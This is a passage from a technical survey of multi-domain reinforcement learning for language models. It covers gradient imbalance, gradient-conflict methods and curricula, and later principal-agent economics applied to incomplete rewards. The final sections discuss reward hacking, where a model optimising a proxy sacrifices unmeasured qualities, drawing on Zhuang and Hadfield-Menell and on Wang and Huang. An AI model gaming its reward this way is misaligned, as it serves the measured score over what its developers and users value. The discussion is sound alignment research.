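In a study from October 2025, Wu and colleagues at Meta measured how gradient size differs between tasks. They used GRPO with verifiable rewards to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. One set of runs mixed four domains: programming-contest code, competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, questions about financial tables and text (FinQA), and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Another set mixed three mathematics tasks: MATH, the harder DeepScaleR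 and basic arithmetic. They sampled all tasks with equal probability, regardless of dataset size.

Measuring a gradient's size is harder than it sounds, because sampling noise makes it look larger. If $\hat g$ is the average of $B$ independent contributions with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2=\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{1}{B}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$$

With so many parameters, the noise term can be large. Wu and colleagues therefore split the batch in two and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients. The halves have independent noise, so the expected inner product is $\lVert g\rVert^2$. To save computation, they measured only the last attention block. The first and middle blocks showed the same pattern in a check on Qwen2.5-3B.

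On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm for code was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematics runs, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, so its gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long. If the other two gradients were equally long, arithmetic would make up 74% of the update at that point, although it supplied a third of the prompts. Imbalances also appeared in the other two models.

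These large gradients did not bring large improvements. Wu and colleagues measured learning gains by comparing the average training reward just before and just after a step. Code had among the lowest gains of the four domains, and arithmetic had the lowest of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had little left to learn in arithmetic, where it finished with 99.2% accuracy, so much of arithmetic's share of the updates was wasted.

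They then tried sampling tasks in proportion to gradient size (more precisely, through a softmax with a floor of 10% per task). If large gradients marked the tasks with the most to gain, this should have raised average accuracy:

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Three maths tasks, equal sampling | Three maths tasks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.37% | 50.46% | 63.33% | 64.20% |
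| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.97% | 60.48% | 69.67% | 66.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62% | 46.12% | 55.60% | 55.20% |

Five of the six averages fell, but most of the differences are small. Qwen2.5-7B's drop on the four domains comes almost entirely from Countdown, which fell from 59% to 53%. In tests of other softmax settings, one setting left the sampling nearly uniform, yet Llama's average fell to 43.69%, a larger change than all but one in the table. The experiment gives no reason to favour tasks with large gradients, but it is only weak evidence that doing so causes harm. Wu and colleagues don't claim that favouring these tasks is consistently worse.

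None of the usual statistics explained the imbalance. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but the same average advantage corresponded to very different gradient sizes in different tasks. Gradients also shrank as a task's reward rose, but reward and gradient size had no consistent relationship across tasks. Prompt length didn't explain the differences either, since FinQA had long prompts and large gradients, while arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the largest gradients of the mathematics tasks. Answer length had no clear relationship to gradient size. Wu and colleagues argue that it shouldn't matter because the loss averages over tokens. That may be true of a task's own average gradient, but not of the task's share of a batch in which all tokens count equally.

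They suggest a mathematical reason why gradient size is a poor guide across tasks. For a task whose objective $J_d$ has a maximum $J_d^*$, and under standard conditions on the shape of the objective,

$$2\mu_d\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\nabla J_d\rVert^2}{J_d^*-J_d}\;\le\;2\beta_d$$

The constants $\mu_d$ and $\beta_d$ describe how steep and curved the objective is. Within one task, the squared gradient therefore roughly tracks the room for improvement, but two tasks with different constants can have the same room for improvement and very different gradients. This explains why the comparison can fail. Why code or arithmetic has large gradients is still unknown, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether shrinking them would help.

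### Gradients that oppose each other

Whether one domain's gradient helps or harms another depends on its direction, which update share ignores. After a small step of size $\eta$ along the combined gradient, the objective of domain $d$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_d\approx\eta\Big(p_d\lVert g_d\rVert^2+\sum_{e\ne d}p_e\,g_d^\top g_e\Big)$$

The squared term is the domain's own contribution, which is never negative. Each term in the sum is another domain's effect. Two gradients *conflict* if their inner product $g_d^\top g_e$ is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

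A model with only two parameters might have a mathematics gradient of $(4,0)$ and a chat gradient of $(-1,1)$. Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. Their sum, $(3,1)$, has an inner product of 12 with the mathematics gradient and −2 with the chat gradient, so a small step along the sum improves mathematics and makes chat worse.

PCGrad, the method introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes the opposing part of each gradient before adding them. If $g_1^\top g_2<0$, it replaces $g_1$ with

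$$\tilde g_1=g_1-\frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and treats $g_2$ in the same way, using the original $g_1$. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. In the example, the mathematics gradient becomes $(2,2)$ and the chat gradient becomes $(0,1)$, so the update is $(2,3)$, which improves both.

The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Kurin and colleagues explain that this gives a direction that improves all tasks, if one exists. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that adjusts task weights during training so that the weighted gradients have similar lengths. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains that GradNorm also aims to make tasks learn at a similar pace, so a task that lags gets a larger target length. GradNorm measures pace by how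 far each loss has fallen. GRPO's loss can't be used to measure pace, because the advantages in each group average to zero, so a developer would have to track rewards instead.

The next table applies each method to the example, with all updates scaled to the same length and the two tasks learning at the same pace for GradNorm:

| Method | Weight on mathematics | Change in mathematics | Change in chat |
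|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50% | +3.79 | −0.63 |
| PCGrad | 29% | +2.22 | +0.28 |
| GradNorm | 26% | +1.53 | +0.54 |
| MGDA | 23% | +0.78 | +0.78 |

Every update here is a weighted sum of the same two gradients. Any fixed weight on mathematics between 20% and 33% would also have improved both tasks. The three methods add the ability to choose the weights automatically and change them at every step.

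PCGrad has less theoretical support than its geometry suggests. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that it has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks. With more tasks, it works well only if it projects in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies the same projection to training tool-using agents, adds that the projection doesn't guarantee improvement with finite steps and noisy gradients.

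### The case for fixed weights

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether automatic weighting in machine translation can reach results that no fixed weighting can. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and plotted the resulting trade-off front between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other automatic methods all landed on that front, so a suitable fixed share would have done as well. In most runs, the weights these methods set barely changed during training.

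Fixed weights did better still when one task had little data. Xin and colleagues paired French (about 41 million examples) with Romanian (about 610,000). One fixed mix, with sampling rates of about 30% and 70%, gave the best test results on both languages. The automatic methods gave the two tasks nearly equal weights and generalised worse.

Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have found larger benefits. Trying only a few learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so a new method can look better because its baseline had a poor learning rate, even when the comparison includes several seeds. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When they used that time to train a deeper model with fixed weights instead, both translation tasks improved.

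Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with equal weights. For example, on Multi-MNIST, a simple benchmark with two digit-recognition tasks, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped after ten runs each. They suggest that specialised optimisers work partly by regularising, which limits overfitting, and that ordinary regularisation provides the same benefit with less computation.

The main argument on the other side is that finding good weights can take many training runs. Chen and colleagues report that GradNorm needed only a few to match or beat an exhaustive search over fixed weights. A search is easy with two tasks, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of domains. Much of this evidence also comes from supervised learning, where the data don't change as the model learns. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, and ties and answer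 lengths shift during the run, so the best weights may shift too.

### Gradient correction in language-model training

Cai and colleagues tested PCGrad on an even mix of mathematics prompts with a verifier and chat prompts with a reward model. One version compared the gradients of the whole model. The other, modular gradient surgery, applied the projection separately to each module, such as an attention block, so that a conflict in one part of the model would not alter the rest:

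| Model | Training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | Modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Overall scores rose by about four points, and chat gained far more than mathematics. Most of Qwen's chat gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where modular surgery raised the score from 26.2 to 59.3. On Llama, whole-model surgery raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5 to 48.3 but lowered the score on another chat benchmark, WildBench, from 15.0 to 2.3. The modular version's overall lead over whole-model surgery was only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. The lead on Llama grew to 2.3 points when Cai and colleagues added instruction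 following as a third domain.

They also tried mixes of 10%, 50% and 90% mathematics for Qwen without surgery. Three ratios are too few to rule out Xin and colleagues' explanation that a well-chosen fixed weight would have done as well.

Yu and colleagues independently tested modular surgery on five domains with three random seeds. It raised the average over ten benchmarks from 48.7 to 49.8 on Qwen3-4B and from 51.4 to 52.6 on Qwen3-8B. DAPO, which does not distinguish between domains, reached 49.9 and 52.7. On a Llama model, modular surgery scored slightly below plain GRPO, at 31.7 against 31.9. Another multi-domain method, curvature-guided policy optimisation (CGPO), scored slightly higher than surgery on the two Qwen3 models, at 50.1 and 53.4. But Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found that plain joint training with equal amounts of data from four domains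 averaged 65.6, against 65.3 for CGPO. This result is best treated as a tie because they ran each method only once.

One reason for the modest gains may be that the gradients of whole domains rarely oppose each other strongly. Ding and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero during joint training. Individual modules consistently conflicted or agreed, however, which supports Cai and colleagues' decision to work at that level. Yu and colleagues likewise found that different prompts had sizeable positive and negative effects on each other, which nearly cancelled in total. Their method, which tries to use both kinds of effect, beat modular surgery by about 2.6 points on each Qwen3 model, though a method usually wins the comparison in the paper that introduces it.

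Noise also pushes measured cosines towards zero, because it lengthens both gradients without adding to their expected inner product. If noise makes each squared length ten times too large, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as about −0.05. Counting negative cosines as conflicts can also mislead, because two unrelated gradients have a negative cosine about half the time. *ACE-SQL* (2026) reports a persistently high share of negative cosines between one model's two roles of choosing database columns and writing the query. It also reports that simply adding the two gradients can make the model worse at both roles, which is better evidence of real conflict than the count alone. PCGrad stabilised training in that case.

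PCGrad removes almost nothing when gradients are nearly perpendicular. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of preference training for models that both interpret and generate images, observes that PCGrad then amounts to plain addition and leaves differences in gradient size untouched. If one of two perpendicular gradients is 5.7 times as long as the other, it keeps 85% of the update. That ratio was the largest between arithmetic and the other mathematics tasks in Wu and colleagues' runs. Correcting the imbalance requires different weights or a different mix of prompts.

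## Which rewards are learned first, and how training schedules respond

The best mix of prompts changes during a run, because the strength of a domain's signal depends on how often the model already succeeds there. The model learns most from a pass/fail reward when it succeeds about half the time, so it tends to improve first in domains where it is already partly competent.

### Signal and success rate

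If a model passes a check with probability $p$, the reward's variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.5$ and vanishes at 0 and 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, derive the corresponding result for GRPO. In a very large group, correct answers get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and wrong ones get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the average absolute advantage is

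$$\mathbb{E}|A|=p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}+(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}=2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

In smaller groups, ties weaken the signal further:

| Success rate | Variance | Average absolute advantage, very large group | Groups of 16 without a tie | Average absolute advantage, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | almost 100% | 0.97 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.14 |

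A weak signal does little harm at 98%, where the model has almost nothing left to learn. At 2% it delays nearly all of the learning. Suppose a single parameter $u$ controls the success rate through $p=\sigma(u)$. Following the gradient of the average reward then gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\big(p(1-p)\big)^2$$

In this model, a task that starts at 2% takes 8.7 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, lowers the exponent from 2 to 3/2 and the ratio to 4.6. Easy rewards can therefore be learned first even in a balanced batch, as the length reward was in Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs.

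### Ray interference

A slow task can also get worse while another improves. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces this to two conditions: the tasks' gradients conflict, and the model learns from data it generates itself, so it learns little about tasks it fails at.

Their smallest example has two prompts and two possible answers, each correct for one of the prompts. Each prompt has its own parameter, and a shared parameter $\theta_3$ favours the first answer over the second. The success rates are

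$$J_1=\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3),\qquad J_2=\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$$

Raising $\theta_3$ helps with one prompt and hurts with the other, and the cosine between the two gradients is always −0.5. Writing $v_k=J_k(1-J_k)$, training on the sum of the rewards gives

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2v_1^2-v_1v_2,\qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt}=2v_2^2-v_1v_2$$

So $J_1$ falls whenever $v_1$ is less than half of $v_2$. If $J_1$ starts at 2% and $J_2$ at 50%, then by the time $J_2$ reaches 98%, $J_1$ has dropped to about 0.4%. Total progress is then about 180 times slower than at the start, and this plateau lasts until $v_2$ has shrunk enough for $J_1$ to recover. In simulations with eight tasks, Schaul and colleagues found that most runs ended up learning the remaining tasks one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last.

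Supervised training on the correct answers removes the plateaus, although the gradients still conflict. Each task's gradient then scales with $1-J_k$ instead of $J_k(1-J_k)$, so failing tasks get the largest gradients. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps less. If we repeat the calculation with this division, $J_1$ falls when $v_1$ is less than a quarter of $v_2$, which is still the case in the example.

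More generally, when the gradients of two tasks have a negative cosine $\rho$, the weaker task stalls or regresses if its gradient is at most $|\rho|$ times as long as the other's. At a cosine of −0.05, the stronger gradient would have to be at least 20 times as long for this to happen. Ding and colleagues measured cosines close to zero between mathematics and question answering, so ray interference is probably uncommon between whole domains. It is more plausible between individual problems, where researchers have looked for it in language models.

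### Tests on language models

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Adding 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time sped up early progress on the hard ones. Progress then levelled off, and the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Adding problems with a 60% success rate instead made the result even worse.

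Qu and colleagues also trained on one hard and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning of the hard one considerably. A related easy problem with a similar success rate did less damage, which suggests that difficulty alone wasn't the cause. It is unclear whether the related problem helped, because they say in one place that learning was slightly faster and in another that it was much slower than training on the hard problem alone.

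Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for interference in the probabilities that a model assigns to answers. A small update on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. As GRPO training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers that the original model had written to other problems. This isn't conclusive evidence of interference, since a model that settles on one correct solution to a problem also makes other correct solutions less likely.

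GRPO raised average accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks, but in ten of them it lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

The proposed remedy, SELF, trains only on problems the model gets wrong when it picks the most likely token at each step. It also penalises the model for forgetting the original model's answers. Given many attempts per problem, models trained with SELF solved more problems than those trained with GRPO in all 12 comparisons, but their single-attempt accuracy was lower in seven. SELF used almost the same amount of computation as GRPO. The experiment changed both the choice of problems and the penalty, so the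 results don't show how much each contributed.

### Filtering prompts without a signal

The simplest schedule is the dynamic sampling mentioned earlier, which replaces tied prompts until the batch is full. The answers to the replaced prompts are discarded, so at a success rate of 2% and with 16 answers per prompt, a model has to write about 58 answers for each prompt kept.

Some filters also remove prompts that are merely very easy or very hard. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented* (2025) bases this on the idea from educational psychology that learning is most efficient at a moderate level of challenge.

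Filtering can't help with problems that the model never solves. Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given 32 attempts at each problem, solved fewer than half of the 17,000 mathematics problems in the DAPO dataset. They keep the unsolved problems in training by adding copies that include the opening of a human solution, just long enough for the model to succeed sometimes. Skills learned on these copies carried over to the original problems, and adding the copies avoided the plateau that easy problems caused. The method requires someone to supply a solution to each problem.

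In a mixed run, filtering also shifts the batch towards domains with fewer ties. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Task GRPO* that ARC puzzles, in which the model infers a rule from examples, tied much more often than Zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles based on clues. When the two were sampled equally, filtering therefore left ARC with less than its intended share of the batch.

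### Sampling by advantage or progress

Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), the method of Chen, Lu and colleagues, treats the choice of domain as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly chooses among options with changing or unknown payoffs. The payoff $r_t(c)$ of category $c$ is its average absolute advantage at step $t$. A running score and a temperature $\tau$ determine how often to sample each category:

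$$Q_{t+1}(c)=\alpha\,r_t(c)+(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(c),\qquad P_t(c)\propto e^{Q_t(c)/\tau}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra and ARC together, with three difficulty levels each, which makes nine categories. This table compares SEC with random sampling, both on the difficulty levels used in training and on a harder one:

| Task | Random, trained levels | SEC, trained levels | Random, harder level | SEC, harder level |
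|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 83.7% | 83.9% | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Zebra | 51.3% | 53.9% | 25.4% | 31.2% |
| ARC | 38.0% | 41.8% | 25.1% | 32.7% |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show that performance on the harder Countdown problems collapsed mid-training under random sampling but not under SEC. In separate runs on single tasks, the benefit of SEC was less consistent for the 7-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse with SEC than with random sampling on harder Countdown and ARC problems.

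SEC needs no extra answers, because GRPO computes the advantages anyway, but it adds settings to tune and relies on predefined categories. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, use a similar score with a bonus for domains that have had few samples:

$$\text{score}(d)=\overline{|A|}_d+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(n_{\text{total}}+1)}{n_d+1}}$$

Here $\overline{|A|}_d$ averages the domain's latest 300 absolute advantages, $n_d$ counts its samples, and $n_{\text{total}}$ counts all samples. On logic puzzles, they report faster learning and better final performance than with uniform sampling. The bonus matters because the default temperature of 0.1 makes sampling very selective. Without the bonus, and with very large groups, a domain with a 50% success rate would get about 1,300 times as many prompts as one with a 2% success rate.

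The absolute advantage measures how much answers to the same prompt differ, not how much the model is learning. A domain stuck at a 10% success rate would keep an average of 0.6 indefinitely. The problem is worse for prompts scored by a reward model. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their average absolute advantage in a large group is always about 0.8, even when the differences are noise. That is higher than for any pass/fail domain with a success rate below 20% or above 80%. In a mixed run, SEC or DUMP could therefore shift sampling towards open-ended conversation, although both papers tested only tasks with verifiable rewards. Wu and colleagues' attempt to sample by gradient size had a similar weakness.

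Another option is to measure progress directly. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) updates a bandit with the difference between a category's current validation accuracy and the moving average of that accuracy. This requires repeated evaluation during training and gives a low score to any task on a plateau. Schaul and colleagues also warn that sampling according to recent progress amplifies the winner-take-all effect.

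### Protecting the weakest domain

Ramesh and colleagues instead give more effort to domains that lag behind. With $K$ domains, their objective is

$$\max_\theta\min_z\;\Big[\sum_k z_kJ_k(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k\Big|z_k-\frac1K\Big|\Big]$$

where $J_k$ is the average reward in domain $k$, less a KL penalty, and the weights $z_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. If $\varepsilon=0$, the minimum puts all the weight on the weakest domain. In practice this worked badly. The weights jumped to whichever task was currently worst, and Countdown got almost no training after the early steps.

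Their method, MT-GRPO, therefore gives each domain a score that combines its reward with its recent improvement $I_k$:

$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k,\qquad \xi_k\leftarrow\xi_k-\beta z_k\Big(s_k-\sum_jz_js_j\Big),\qquad z=\operatorname{softmax}(\xi)$$

Domains with below-average scores gain weight. MT-GRPO measures improvement by comparing GRPO's objective for a domain before and after an update. It also needs the reward term because the level of that objective doesn't reflect how well the model is doing.

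The weights set each domain's share of the prompts, because GRPO's normalization would cancel them if they multiplied the rewards. When all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, MT-GRPO replaces that prompt with another from the same domain, up to a limit, to keep the batch close to the intended proportions.

In the three-task experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, MT-GRPO's accuracy on the weakest task was at least six points higher than every alternative's, including versions of SEC, and its average accuracy was also higher. SEC combined with DAPO kept favouring Countdown after the model was already good at it. With nine tasks and $\lambda=1.2$, MT-GRPO beat plain GRPO by 16 points and DAPO by six on the weakest task, but lost some average accuracy.

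The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, ARC and science questions. At $\lambda=0.2$, MT-GRPO beat DAPO by 12.6 points on ARC, the weakest task. Despite the extra sampling, it reached DAPO's final ARC accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3.

This approach requires rewards to share a common scale, as does taking the minimum of several rewards on one answer. Ramesh and colleagues leave rewards that a program can't check to future work. Even two accuracies may not be comparable, since 30% could be excellent on olympiad problems and poor on arithmetic. Adjusting the weights of several rewards on the same answer raises the same problem, as when Wang, Chen and colleagues apply a discount when a reward has a practical ceiling.

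### Cheap progress and impossible progress

To raise the average score, a developer should train on whichever domain gains the most points from another step. If coding is at 70% and still improving while a puzzle domain is stuck at 20%, that means training more on coding. Strictly maximising the lowest score puts all the training into puzzles, and if the puzzle score never improves, the model gains nothing from the run.

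Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that a substantial share of the hard examples they studied stayed unlearnable even when the model sometimes produced correct answers. Existing optimisation and sampling techniques did not solve the problem.

MT-GRPO's improvement term doesn't protect against this case. A domain with a low reward and no improvement gets a low score, so its weight rises, whereas a progress-based sampler would reduce its share. Giving the domain more weight makes sense if other domains are holding it back, but not if the model can't learn it. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the weakest tasks improved with extra training, so the results favour MT-GRPO but don't show how it handles a domain that can't improve.

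A developer can distinguish the two cases by training a copy of the model on the weak domain alone. If the copy improves, the domain should get more weight in the mixed run. If it doesn't, the developer needs better data, easier versions of the problems or a stronger starting model before putting more effort into that domain. Schaul and colleagues propose a similar check for interference, using a separate network for each task.

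## Why qualities that are poorly measured lose effort

Sampling schedules move effort between domains that all have rewards, but many qualities that developers value have no reward because they are hard to measure at scale. For example, a verifier can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a reader could follow the argument. Decades ago, economists studied this problem in employment contracts and showed when rewarding one quality damages another.

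### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

Let $t_1$ be effort on the measured task and $t_2$ effort on the unmeasured one. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for each unit of effort on task $i$, and bears a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. A worker who does some of both tasks will adjust each effort until its pay rate equals its marginal cost:

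$$\alpha_1=\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1},\qquad \alpha_2=\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2}$$

If the cost depends only on total effort, another hour costs the worker the same on either task. The two derivatives are then equal, so the worker does both tasks only if $\alpha_1=\alpha_2$. At unequal rates, the worker puts all their effort into the better-paid task. The employer can't pay for something that nobody measures, so $\alpha_2=0$, and any positive $\alpha_1$ reduces $t_2$ to zero.

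Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still does something. Suppose the worker's cost of effort is $\frac12(t_1+t_2-4)^2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the hours spent on each task. On a fixed wage, the worker works four hours and has no reason not to split them evenly if asked. If the employer instead pays 1 per hour for the measured task, the worker works five hours, all on that task. If the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, the employer has paid for an extra hour and gets nothing of value. A fixed wage is then the best contract, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

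This harsh result requires the tasks to be perfect substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the general definitions: tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. The following cost function lets the interaction $c$ vary, and at $c=1$ it matches the example above apart from a constant:

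$$C=\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+c\,t_1t_2-2(1+c)(t_1+t_2)$$

| Relation between tasks | $c$ | Effort on a fixed wage (measured, unmeasured) | Effort at a rate of 1 (measured, unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Partial substitutes | 0.5 | 2, 2 | 3.33, 1.33 |
| Independent | 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 2, 2 | 3.33, 2.67 |

With complements, paying for the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate when the worker does some of both. Without their term for risk, it is

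$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and $C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$ are second derivatives of the cost. In the example, $C_{12}/C_{22}=c$. If both values are 1, the best rate is 0.5 for the partial substitutes and 1.5 for the complements. If the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one, the best rate for the partial substitutes is −0.5, a penalty for doing a useful task.

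Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives, and also giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. Training a specialist model for each domain divides the work in a similar way.

### Leaving a quality out of the objective

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this kind of economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They argue that developers should expect rewards, like contracts, to be incomplete, instead of blaming every gap on poor engineering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined how much harm an incomplete reward can do.

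In this model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. An AI system optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy.

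Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, no attribute can go below zero, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are zero.

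The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising *any* fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. For every level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than $u$. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the example, the floor at zero limits how far true value can fall. If the resource limit applied to the plain sum of the attributes instead of the sum of their squares, the system could trade each unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and true value would never fall below the limit.

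One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. This is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The KL penalty is a crude attempt at this, since it discourages every kind of change, whether or not the change matters.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the developer should stop. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Dai and colleagues did something similar by collecting new human labels in each round of safety training. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

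### How well the models fit gradient training

A worker chooses how to spend the day by comparing pay rates, whereas in gradient descent, training on a measured quality affects an unmeasured one through the inner product of their gradients, just as training on one domain affects another. A negative inner product corresponds to substitutes and a positive one to complements. Perpendicular gradients leave the unmeasured quality unchanged, while perfect substitution would drive it to zero.

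Experiments have produced more than one of these outcomes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made Fu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model worse at following instructions, but hardly affected Wei and colleagues' model. Yin and colleagues found weak conversation scores after mathematics training, which could reflect neglect as well as damage.

The KL-regularised optimum gives a more exact test. Its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the average of any unmeasured quality $u$ changes with the strength of optimisation according to

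$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Cov}(r,u)$$

The quality therefore falls only if high-scoring answers tend to have less of it. Suppose half of a reference model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers are clear, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Optimising a pass/fail reward for correctness then raises the share of clear answers from 50% towards 60%. If the percentages were swapped, that share would fall towards 40%, but no further.

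Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes sink to their minimum because their proxy always rewards a little more of what it measures. A pass/fail verifier has a ceiling, so once an answer is correct, the policy gains nothing by giving up clarity. A reward model usually has no such ceiling, which makes their warning more relevant to learned rewards. (Real runs don't reach the exact optimum, so unmeasured qualities can also drift for other reasons.)

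In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI systems directly. They grant that a trained model may not literally allocate effort, and claim only that it behaves *as if* it did. Each quality $i$ has a true weight $w_i$ and, if evaluators measure it, a reward weight $r_i$. The model behaves as if its weights were

$$\tilde w_i=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i\ \text{ if measured},\qquad \tilde w_i=(1-\lambda)w_i\ \text{ if not}$$

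where $\lambda$ is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's true goal, drives behaviour. They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more than their ideal share of a fixed effort budget, and get less under mild conditions. Suppose there are two qualities with $w_1=w_2=r_1=1$, $\lambda=0.5$, and quality that grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split is even, but the measured quality gets 80%.

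Wang and Huang describe this distortion as inevitable, but that conclusion depends heavily on two of their assumptions. They assume that each unit of effort serves only one quality and that the budget is fixed, so the qualities have to compete. A skill such as careful reasoning can serve several qualities at once. They also compare the trained model's allocation with an ideal one, not with its allocation before training. If training multiplied the budget by more than 2.5, a quality whose share fell from 50% to 20% would still get more effort than before. Their analysis fits best where the budget is fixed, as when several qualities compete for space in an answer of limited length.

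### Why guessing pays

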